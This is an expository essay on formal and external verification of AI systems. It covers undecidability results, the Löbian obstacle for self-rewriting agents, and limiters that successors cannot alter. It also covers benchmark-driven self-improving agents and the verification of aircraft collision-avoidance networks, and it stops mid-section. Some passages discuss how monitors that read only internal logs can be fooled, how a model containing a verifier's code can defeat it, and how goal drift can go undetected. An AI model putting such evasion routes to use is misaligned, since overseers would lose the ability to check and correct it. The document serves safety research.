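# Formal specification and external verification of bounded properties in AI systems

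## What a system cannot certify about itself, and what an outside check can

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precise specification. In most modern work, a program checks the proof. Engineers have applied the technique for decades to processors, railway signalling and flight software. Applying it to artificial intelligence is newer and harder, because most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure, not a programmer.

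Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what verification can establish. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Twenty years later, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer, for every program, any non-trivial question about what programs do. These theorems do not show that nobody can verify an AI system, or that a system cannot verify itself but an outsider can, although writers on AI safety sometimes cite them as evidence for one claim or the other. The errors in both readings are easiest to see in a program that contains no AI.

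### A sorting program and its checker

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, in a form that a program can check. For a program that puts a school's class register into alphabetical order, the specification might require that each name in the output comes no later in the alphabet than the next, and that the output contains exactly the names in the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

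A specification with both clauses may still not give the school what it wanted. Suppose it compares names by the numeric codes that computers assign to characters. Capital letters have lower codes than small ones, so "Zimmer" comes before "adams", and a program can meet the specification while listing names in an order teachers don't want. The difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted from it is the *specification gap*. A proof cannot close this gap because it takes the specification as given.

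A *verifier* is a program or procedure that decides whether to accept a claim that a specification holds. The simplest verifier for the register runs the program and checks the results. There are 1,110 possible lists of one to three names drawn from a stock of ten, and if the program meets the specification on all of them, the verifier has proved a *bounded property*, meaning a property limited to stated inputs, a stated length of run, a stated probability or a single output. Any list on which the program fails is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the specification. A more advanced verifier could analyze the program's text and prove, by induction on the length of the list, that the program sorts lists of every length.

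A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only true claims, and *complete* if it settles every case put to it, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that never accepts anything is sound, though useless.

The sorting program could also print, beside each name, its position in the original register. A checker could then confirm the second clause by ticking off positions in one pass, without knowing how the program sorts. The positions are a *certificate*, evidence attached to a claim that lets a verifier check it without trusting whoever made it. Wrong positions fail the check even if the sorting program is buggy or malicious.

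The school still has to trust the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, such as the checker, its logic and the hardware. A proof usually also relies on an *environment assumption* about the world outside the system. Here, it might be that nobody edits the register while the program is reading it.

If the sorting program prints "sorted successfully" at the end of its run, that is *self-certification*, a system's assessment of its own behaviour based on its own reasoning and records. The separate checker does *external verification*, a check by a procedure that the checked system neither runs nor can alter. Most people would rightly put more weight on the separate checker, though the reason has little to do with Rice's or Gödel's theorems.

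### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program outputs, if anything, for each input. "Sorts every list correctly" is semantic, while "has fewer than 500 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to the theorem, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always finish with a correct answer about whether that program has the property.

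The proof is short. Suppose such a decider exists and call it D. Pick one program, Good, that has the property and another, Bad, that lacks it. Now write a program R that does the following with any input:

- R obtains a copy of its own text. (Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that a programmer can always arrange this.)
- R runs D on that text. D always finishes, by assumption, so R gets past this step.
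- If D outputs "yes", R does exactly what Bad would do with the input. If D outputs "no", R does exactly what Good would do.

If D outputs "yes" for R, R behaves like Bad on every input and so lacks the property. If D outputs "no", R behaves like Good and has it. D is wrong about R either way, so D cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to AI. The specification is a judge function, a program that returns true or false for each input-output pair. Here R is a model that contains a copy of the verifier's code and runs it on itself. Whenever the verifier passes the model as aligned, the model produces an output that the judge rejects.

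The theorem applies only to a procedure that must be right about every program. It does not prevent us from settling the question for a single fixed program. For the register sorter, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct, and a proof by induction shows which. The theorem also does not apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown". In the proof above, D would have avoided the contradiction if it had answered "unknown" for R.

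This second freedom supports a whole branch of software engineering. Whether a program always finishes is the textbook example of an undecidable question, but *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) notes that "proving termination is not always impossible". A tool that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, so the hard part is making that answer rare. The paper's method builds a termination argument from separate pieces, which lets it scale to large programs, and a theorem based on Ramsey's justifies combining them. A commentary in Communications of the ACM played up the apparent conflict with undecidability, but acknowledged that the three researchers do not claim to have solved the halting problem.

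### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal theory here means a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether a proof is correct. A program can therefore also list all the theorems, if it runs for ever. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is one example. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly everything they do, is a much stronger one. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Numbers can encode proofs, so a theory T with enough arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, including "T is consistent", usually written Con(T).

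By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, written Con(T). The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, inside T, to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also verify that proof and so refute G, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do.

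Con(T) may still be provable in another theory, as when ZFC proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be little evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency. A program's message "sorted successfully" is weak evidence for the same reason, since a broken program could print it too. Most ordinary claims about programs don't run into this limit. For example, quite modest arithmetic is enough to prove that the register program sorts every list.

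Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends Gödel's second theorem from consistency to self-trust in general. For any sentence φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. To derive this from Gödel's theorem, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and let T′ be T with the negation of φ added as an axiom. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent, and T′ can prove that equivalence, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ must be inconsistent, which means T proves φ.

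By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Someone reasoning in T can still check a particular proof of φ by following its steps, and can conclude φ without assuming that T's proofs are trustworthy in general. The problem arises when a system must accept conclusions before seeing their proofs, as a self-rewriting agent must when it approves its successor.

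### The certifier inside, and the same certifier outside

In 2026, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack applied this material to AI in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, an article from his research programme, Reflexive Reality. He claims that no "diagonal-capable" system has a "total internal self-certifier" for any non-trivial extensional (semantic) property. A diagonal-capable system can represent its own computations and express questions about itself. A total internal self-certifier is a procedure that the system runs on itself, using only its own resources, and that returns a correct yes or no in every case.

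Spivack's proof sketch encodes the question "Does the certifier output 'no' on this encoding?" and shows that either answer leads to a contradiction. The sketch covers only this unusual question. To cover an arbitrary property, such as never recommending a fatal dose, it needs the switch between Good and Bad from Rice's proof. With that step added, the theorem is believable and not very surprising, since it is close to Rice's theorem with D placed inside the system it evaluates. Spivack reports that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted the formal version with no added axioms. If so, the conclusion follows from his definitions, but Lean does not check whether a particular AI system satisfies them.

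Reflexive Reality's *Research Abstracts* states the theorem's premises more carefully than the article does. The theorem requires a fixed-point premise, which in effect means that the system can build a self-referring program like R, and it requires that the system can invert a verdict. Without the fixed-point premise, total internal verifiers can exist, and Spivack gives a toy example. The article asserts that all capable AI systems meet this premise. That seems plausible for an agent that writes and runs code, if we treat its memory as unlimited. It seems wrong for a single pass through a neural network, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a fixed-size input and cannot run arbitrary programs.

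The theorem also applies only to total self-certification, so a system that certified three facts about itself and abstained on everything else would not contradict it. Spivack concludes that a system's statement "I am aligned" is not evidence of alignment. That seems sound as advice, but the better reason for it is simply that a misaligned system can print the same sentence.

Spivack also writes that the theorem limits internal self-certification and "does not constrain what external verification can achieve". This is correct as a report of the theorem's wording, because the hypothesis mentions only an internal certifier, but it is misleading about external verification. The proof of Rice's theorem does not depend on where D runs. Even if D runs on a different computer controlled by a different company, R still defeats it, since R needs only a copy of D's text.

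*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) proves that no program can always finish and correctly judge whether a system will keep the goal it was given, a major concern about long-running AI agents. The proof covers deterministic systems with a finite description, unlimited memory and no limit on running time. Each system pursues its authorised goal in mode 0 and a different goal in mode 1. For any program P and input x, one can build a system that starts in mode 0, simulates P on x at a rate of at most one instruction per step, and switches permanently to mode 1 if the simulation halts. This system keeps its goal for ever exactly when P never halts on x. A certifier that always finished and always judged goal-keeping correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

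Their corollary shows that placing the verifiers outside the system cannot make the same question decidable over the same class of systems, because a single Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can simulate any number of computable verifiers and any computable rule for combining their verdicts. Hiding the verifier does not help either, because the systems that Li and colleagues build, unlike R, contain no reference to it.

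The title of the preprint puts human judgment at the centre, and Li and colleagues justify this on the grounds that somebody must have the authority to set the goal and to change it. Their theorem does not directly support the case for human judgment. An outside oracle that allowed complete certification would have to compute something no Turing machine can, and Li and colleagues say that a claim about a human or physical realisation of such an oracle would need a separate argument.

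One of Spivack's own abstracts shows that the same barrier also applies to outside checkers. It treats a group of verifiers, together with its rule for combining verdicts, as one system that tries to certify everything about itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers chains of supervisors, in which a second AI audits the first and a third audits the second. He argues that a supervisor able to judge everything about a fully general system must be fully general too, so the undecidability recurs at every level.

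### Three remedies for three different troubles

Discussions of verification often don't distinguish between asking a narrower question, reasoning in a stronger theory, and having somebody else do the checking.

A verifier can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by narrowing either the property or the class of systems. Li and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply when the property covers a prescribed finite horizon, because a verifier can simulate the system for that many steps and observe the result. Melo and colleagues recommend narrowing the class of systems, by building them from a finite set of components proved to have a property, using only operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so even though there are infinitely many of them, nobody has to decide anything about arbitrary programs. Halting is their simplest example. Each layer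 of an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

If a network's input has a fixed length of L bits, a verifier can in principle decide any question about its outputs that a program can judge, by trying all 2^L inputs. At 300 bits, there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe, so practical checkers of neural networks need cleverer methods, which still take a lot of computation. Melo and colleagues also describe a system that avoids the need to verify the network. It runs the judge function on each output and, when the judge rejects one, returns a substitute that the judge is known to approve. The combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever model it contains, provided that the model halts. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people intend, which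 is the specification gap.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks this escape fails. He grants that exhaustive search settles any one fixed finite structure, but cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence holds in all finite structures, or even list the sentences that do. He concludes that no algorithm can verify safety across every finite configuration that a self-modifying system might turn into, and that even the single fixed case can be intractable in the worst case. He compares the fixed case to chess, which is finite but too large to search exhaustively.

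Trakhtenbrot's theorem undercuts the idea that finiteness by itself makes verification easy. It does much less damage to the proposal of Melo and colleagues because, like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a general procedure, in this case one that decides all sentences. A particular sentence about all finite stacks of layers can still have a three-line proof by induction, as the one about halting does. Gumbau Mezquita derives a "dichotomy" on which only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. This result is limited in a similar way, because it assumes an arbitrary computable rule of self-modification. A designer who allows only changes that come with a proof avoids that assumption but must refuse some harmless changes, which Gumbau Mezquita would rightly call a sacrifice of generality.

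The way around the limits set by Gödel's and Löb's theorems is to use a stronger theory. Adding Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, to T as an axiom gives a new theory that trivially proves Con(T). The new theory does not prove its own consistency, so the step can be repeated. Turing studied such sequences in 1939, and Li and colleagues recount the results. With suitable choices along the way, every true statement of the form "this checkable property holds for all whole numbers" becomes provable at some stage. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that adding a stronger principle at each stage makes every true statement of arithmetic provable. The difficulty is making those choices, because the stages continue past all the finite ones, and some of the labels that specify how to continue are invalid, with no mechanical test that always tells which. Anyone who uses the stronger theory therefore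 has to trust it on grounds that the theory does not supply. Rice's theorem also still applies, so a program that searches the theorems of a stronger theory can settle more cases but never all of them.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) illustrate this trade-off in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* by proving that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. The result depends heavily on their definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution, so one instance that it has no chance of solving disqualifies it. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always finish, and consider a program that runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program finishes, the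 program loops forever; otherwise it stops at once. A safe A cannot give that answer, because it would be false, so the program stops. A human who trusts A can write this argument down as a proof, but A can never output the conclusion, so it is not an AGI.

The human has one premise that A lacks, which is that A is safe. This premise plays the same role as Con(T), and the human's proof is exactly as reliable as the trust behind it. A successor given the premise handles the program easily, though Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a new program defeats the successor in the same way. They acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that the failures are worst cases. They also show that for any time limit, there is a program that a few lines of argument prove will not halt within the limit, but a safe and trusted system needs nearly that much time to answer. Bounding the question therefore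 makes it possible for the system to answer, but doing so can take a lot of computing time.

Having a separate party do the checking addresses both dishonesty and shared error. The sorting program can print "sorted successfully" over a scrambled list, but a checker that it cannot alter will detect the failure. How much a second party adds depends on what it can see. Li and colleagues prove a limit on monitors that read only a system's internal record. If two possible runs leave identical records, but the system kept its goal in one and drifted in the other, such a monitor must give the same verdict on both and is therefore wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, and the result holds even if the monitors are not computable.

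Their example is a coding agent told to update a service that it can reach only through an alias. The alias leads to the right service in one environment and the wrong one in another, but the agent receives identical responses in both. Examining the logs therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, while checking an authenticated identity for the service can. Spivack has a related result for groups of verifiers. If all the members cover the same claims, the group certifies no more than any one member does, and only members with different coverage can extend what it certifies. Stated this way, the result is almost just the fact that the union of identical sets is the same set, but it is relevant to proposals to have one language model grade another of the same family.

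The checker for the class register uses two of these remedies and does not need the stronger theory. Its job is feasible because the question is small, and its verdict is credible because the sorting program cannot interfere with it. Independence alone would not enable it to handle large questions, as Li and colleagues' corollary shows.

### Complexity as a supposed limit

A different argument is meant to apply to single outputs, which the theorems so far do not cover. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy governing the output. P(x) is the claim that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For example, a string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity,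 while the complexity of a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits.

Hasan's theorem is that, for any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, there is a threshold for n above which T proves no statement of the form "x complies and K(x) is greater than n". Suppose T proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then, for any such n, a short program could list the proofs of T, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form for that n, and print its x. The program is a fixed text plus the digits of n, so its length is a constant plus a multiple of log n. K(x) is therefore smaller than n once n is large. But T is sound, so the statement is true and K(x) is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

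The proof is correct, but it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with an added clause about compliance that the proof does not depend on. T cannot prove "K(x) is greater than n" for large n, so it cannot prove that claim together with any other, however obvious. Hasan's corollary about compliance itself, that no fixed sound verifier can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound, does not follow from this and is false as a general statement.

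Suppose a string x complies exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all strings then comply, which satisfies the richness condition that Hasan places on policies, and the compliant strings include some of every complexity. For each of them, any theory with a little arithmetic can prove that the first bit is 0. The same holds for more realistic policies. Checking whether a car kept the minimum stopping distance means comparing two numbers, even if the sensor readings around them are as random as coin tosses. T can prove the result of that comparison, but it cannot prove that the readings were random.

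For some policies, any given sound theory will be unable to prove that certain compliant outputs comply. These are the policies for which no program can list the compliant cases, such as "the code in this output must never loop forever, on any input". This limit follows from results by Turing and Rice and does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

Hasan's proposed remedy fits badly with the corollary. He argues that each output should carry its own proof of compliance, so that the verifier checks a proof and need not characterise all valid behaviour. But he has already defined verification in terms of a fixed proof checker for T, which accepts only proofs in T. If "x complies" had no proof in T, there would be nothing to attach. The proposal is still useful because finding a proof can take enormously longer than checking it. Similarly, when the sorting program handed over the original positions,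 the checker for the class register could tick them off in one pass without sorting anything.

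## Self-rewriting agents that must approve their successors

A program that may rewrite any part of itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to accept. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed accepting a rewrite only after proving that it helps. His machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which works through possible rewrites and proofs about them. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the machine's total expected reward over its remaining lifetime, with computing time counted against it.

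The searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewriting program now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that program, which may replace all of the code, including the searcher. Leaving the code unchanged would let the machine keep searching and perhaps find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now has higher utility than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the resources and the initial search strategy.

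This guarantee depends on the axioms. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is optimal. The machine must also skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this limit, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But it is hard to prove the benefit of even an ordinary rewrite, such as one in which the machine replaces itself with a copy that has a slightly better proof searcher.

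### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), study agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The design then repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after finding a proof in a theory T that the action is safe. Its successor follows the same rule with the same theory, but runs faster. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that everything the successor does will be safe. It might try to get one as follows:

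1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves in T that the successor takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. The agent wants to conclude that the successor takes b only if b really is safe.
3. To draw that conclusion for every b, it needs the sentence "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only for actions that T already proves safe.

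For example, suppose T proves that flooding the building is not safe. Proving the sentence in step 3 for flooding would then amount to proving T's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

The agent could avoid the general sentence by working out in advance every action the successor might take and proving each one safe. But then it would have done all of the successor's thinking itself, and the reason for building a faster successor is to find actions the agent hasn't thought of.

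This problem does not imply that the successor is dangerous, since it arises even when the successor is an exact copy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Such an agent faces the problem even if it never rewrites itself, because continuing to run until tomorrow also means handing control to a successor.

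Letting an agent trust whatever its successor proves leads to a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but may wait whenever it can prove that the button will still be pressed. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Because today's agent trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

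### What the ways out cost

One workaround is a chain of successively weaker theories. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, but after five generations the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve any successor. The chain can be longer if it starts at one of the infinite stages that Turing studied, but it is still finite because no sequence of such stages can descend forever. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, which is a drawback for a system meant to improve itself.

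The chain is unnecessary if an outside verifier reasons in T₁ and all the agents reason in T₀. The verifier can approve any number of successive agents, and none has to reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. But every handover has to go through the verifier, and by the same argument the verifier cannot approve a replacement for itself that reasons in T₁. People have to trust T₁ on other grounds, and the agents can never move to a stronger theory of their own.

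*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if the environment has a particular causal structure and the agents can prove certain basic facts about it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent can approve a successor without being certain that the successor's conclusions are true, but its approval is then a judgement of what is likely, which is weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong.

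For safety purposes, the most useful approach may be to require the agent to prove only that one fixed safety property will survive in its successor, not that the successor's reasoning is trustworthy in general. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, thought that proofs about AI were generally premature because the specifications were still unclear, but they made an exception for this problem. Kumar states the goal as a system that always satisfies some safety property and can otherwise improve itself in any way.

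### A valve and its limiter

Suppose a program controls a valve whose setting must stay between 0 and 100, and is about to hand over to a successor S whose code nobody has read. Whatever number u comes out of S goes to a limiter, and only the limiter's output L(u) reaches the valve:

- If u is below 0, L(u) = 0.
- If u is between 0 and 100, L(u) = u.
- If u is above 100, L(u) = 100.

If S produces something that isn't a number, or produces nothing in time, the limiter sends 0.

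Every case gives a setting between 0 and 100, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't mention S, so it covers a buggy or hostile successor as well as a good one. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the program from carrying out the proof in T, because the program never infers that a setting is safe from the fact that S proved it safe. The result extends to all later generations by induction, as long as each rewrite replaces only S and leaves the limiter and the wiring unchanged.

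That last condition matters most. If S can write to the memory that holds the limiter, the proof needs the extra premise that S never will, and no program can decide that for every possible S. It doesn't help to design S to replace the limiter only after proving in T that the new one is safe, because to approve that design in advance, the program would again need "if T proves that this limiter is safe, then it is safe" for every possible limiter. So it is better to put the limiter on a separate controller, or in memory that the hardware prevents S from changing. The trusted base then includes that hardware and the motor that turns the valve.

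This restriction can be relaxed when u has few enough possible values. Suppose u is a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, and any new limiter must answer within a fixed number of steps and keep no memory between answers. A checker can then test the limiter on every value. T proves outright that any limiter that passes keeps to the range, because the test covers every case in the claim. The program can therefore approve in advance a successor that may install any limiter that passes, but S must now be unable to alter the checker.

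The proof does not establish that the settings are good. S could hold the valve at 100 until a tank overflows, or swing it between 0 and 100 until the motor burns out, and still meet the specification.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes working software built on a similar principle. It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change how it works while it is running. Each change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever already worked still gives the same result. The small core of the proof checker Lean checks the proof. In one example, a program gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) remains 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for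 it. Programs can even change the rule for accepting changes, but that change must pass a further check one level up. A language model can write both the changes and the proofs, because the guarantee depends on Lean's core, not on who wrote them.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Recent work on self-improving systems has mostly abandoned proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help a coding agent in the setup the tool was designed for but confuse the agent in another. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

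The system starts from a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent rewrites only the code around it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system first tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on a larger set if the agent can still edit code. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

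After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect when an agent is selected partly because it got lucky on the search tasks. The improvement also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

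Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. When the original agent made all the modifications, the gains soon tapered off, and without the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

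A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes selected for coding performance alone could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, which could grow over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits and could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, which would play much the same role as the valve's limiter.

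Other systems keep fewer of their parts fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the slightly older Gödel Agent as systems in which even the procedure for making modifications is editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, and that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is meant to approximate the Gödel machine's focus on long-term benefit, but it is still an estimate. Of the recent systems described here, only Amin's interpreter requires a proof before each change.

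### Predicting whether safety survives a rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide whether a verified safety property will still hold after a system next modifies itself. He models self-modification as a rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. The rule always finishes, and if two programs behave alike, so do their successors. He assumes that any program with no output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

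A program is steady if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Because the successor's behaviour depends only on the program's behaviour, steadiness is a semantic property. The silent program is steady and the safe program with an unsafe successor is not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is steady.

This proof is correct, but the corollary that Gumbau Mezquita draws from it is false. The corollary states that no algorithm can decide whether the successor is safe, even given that the current program is safe. But steadiness may be undecidable only because it is hard to tell whether the *current* program is safe, which the corollary takes as given. His own example of a rule that meets the assumptions is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means answering every input, and the rule always produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. No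 successor is ever safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right.

A weaker version of the corollary does hold. Suppose the valve has no limiter, and a controller is safe if it never outputs a number outside the range from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the rewriting rule produces a successor that runs the old controller on input 1 and, if that run finishes, outputs 200. For any program M, we can write a controller that outputs 50 for every input, except that on input 1 it runs M first. This controller is safe whatever M does, but its successor is unsafe exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could predict the successor's safety would solve the halting problem. So for *some* rewriting rules, no algorithm can predict the successor's safety for every controller. This is true even though a program can satisfy the safety property by doing nothing, a kind of property that Gumbau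 Mezquita's assumptions exclude.

With the limiter back in place, the 200 becomes 100 and no prediction is needed. This is also a counterexample to his "dichotomy" between lasting certification and continued change, because controllers behind the limiter can keep changing in every generation without end, and the same short proof covers them all. Restricting the rewriting rule does lose some generality, but for the valve it rules out only settings that nobody wanted. The loss could be much larger for a requirement like "never mislead the operator", for which nobody knows how to write the limiter.

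He argues that chains of supervisors face a dilemma. If a supervisor is weaker than the system it audits, it checks only part of that system's behaviour, and a program that behaves well on exactly that part will pass the audit even if it misbehaves elsewhere. If the supervisor is strong enough to avoid this, it is as hard to certify as the system it audits, so the chain never ends.

I think a fixed proof checker escapes both halves.

 

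The weak supervisors in his proof judge a program only by its outputs on a finite list of inputs. A proof checker examines an argument about the code, and that argument can cover infinitely many inputs, as the induction for the register sorter did. His theorem assumes that each strong supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. A checker that never changes its own code doesn't meet that assumption, however capable the system that writes the proofs is. The chain can end at such a checker, which then belongs to the trusted base.

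Gumbau Mezquita's point about timing applies to any verifier, including a fixed one. Checking takes time, and a new version that starts work before the check finishes acts unchecked until then. The remedy is to wait for the result, as Schmidhuber's machine does by rewriting itself only after it has the proof.

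## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked over whole regions of input

The proof about the valve's limiter needed one case for each line of the limiter's definition. A trained neural network can have far more cases than anyone could list, but a verifier can still cover every input in a region. Researchers have tested this most often on a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

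### The prototype and one of its properties

Large commercial aircraft already carry a system that helps prevent mid-air collisions. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu, which advises only on horizontal turns. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks to test a new verifier.

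Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder):

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Two further quantities determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the system uses nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each combination has its own network, for a total of 45.

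A network outputs five scores, one for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The network has six layers of 50 neurons between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

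Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score. As inequalities, the situation is:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- v_own ≥ 980
- v_int ≥ 960

For every such input, the score for "clear of conflict" must be greater than the smallest of the other four scores. The verifier negates this requirement and searches the region for an input whose "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four. If no such input exists, the property holds.

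Property 3 is a modest requirement. At these speeds, two aircraft at the same altitude are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than three degrees in that time. A proof of Property 3 shows that the network advises a turn, but not that the turn comes early enough to help.

### Bounding a network over a region

Tests alone cannot establish Property 3, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and a wrong advisory could lie between any two that someone has tried. A verifier can instead carry bounds for the whole region through the network:

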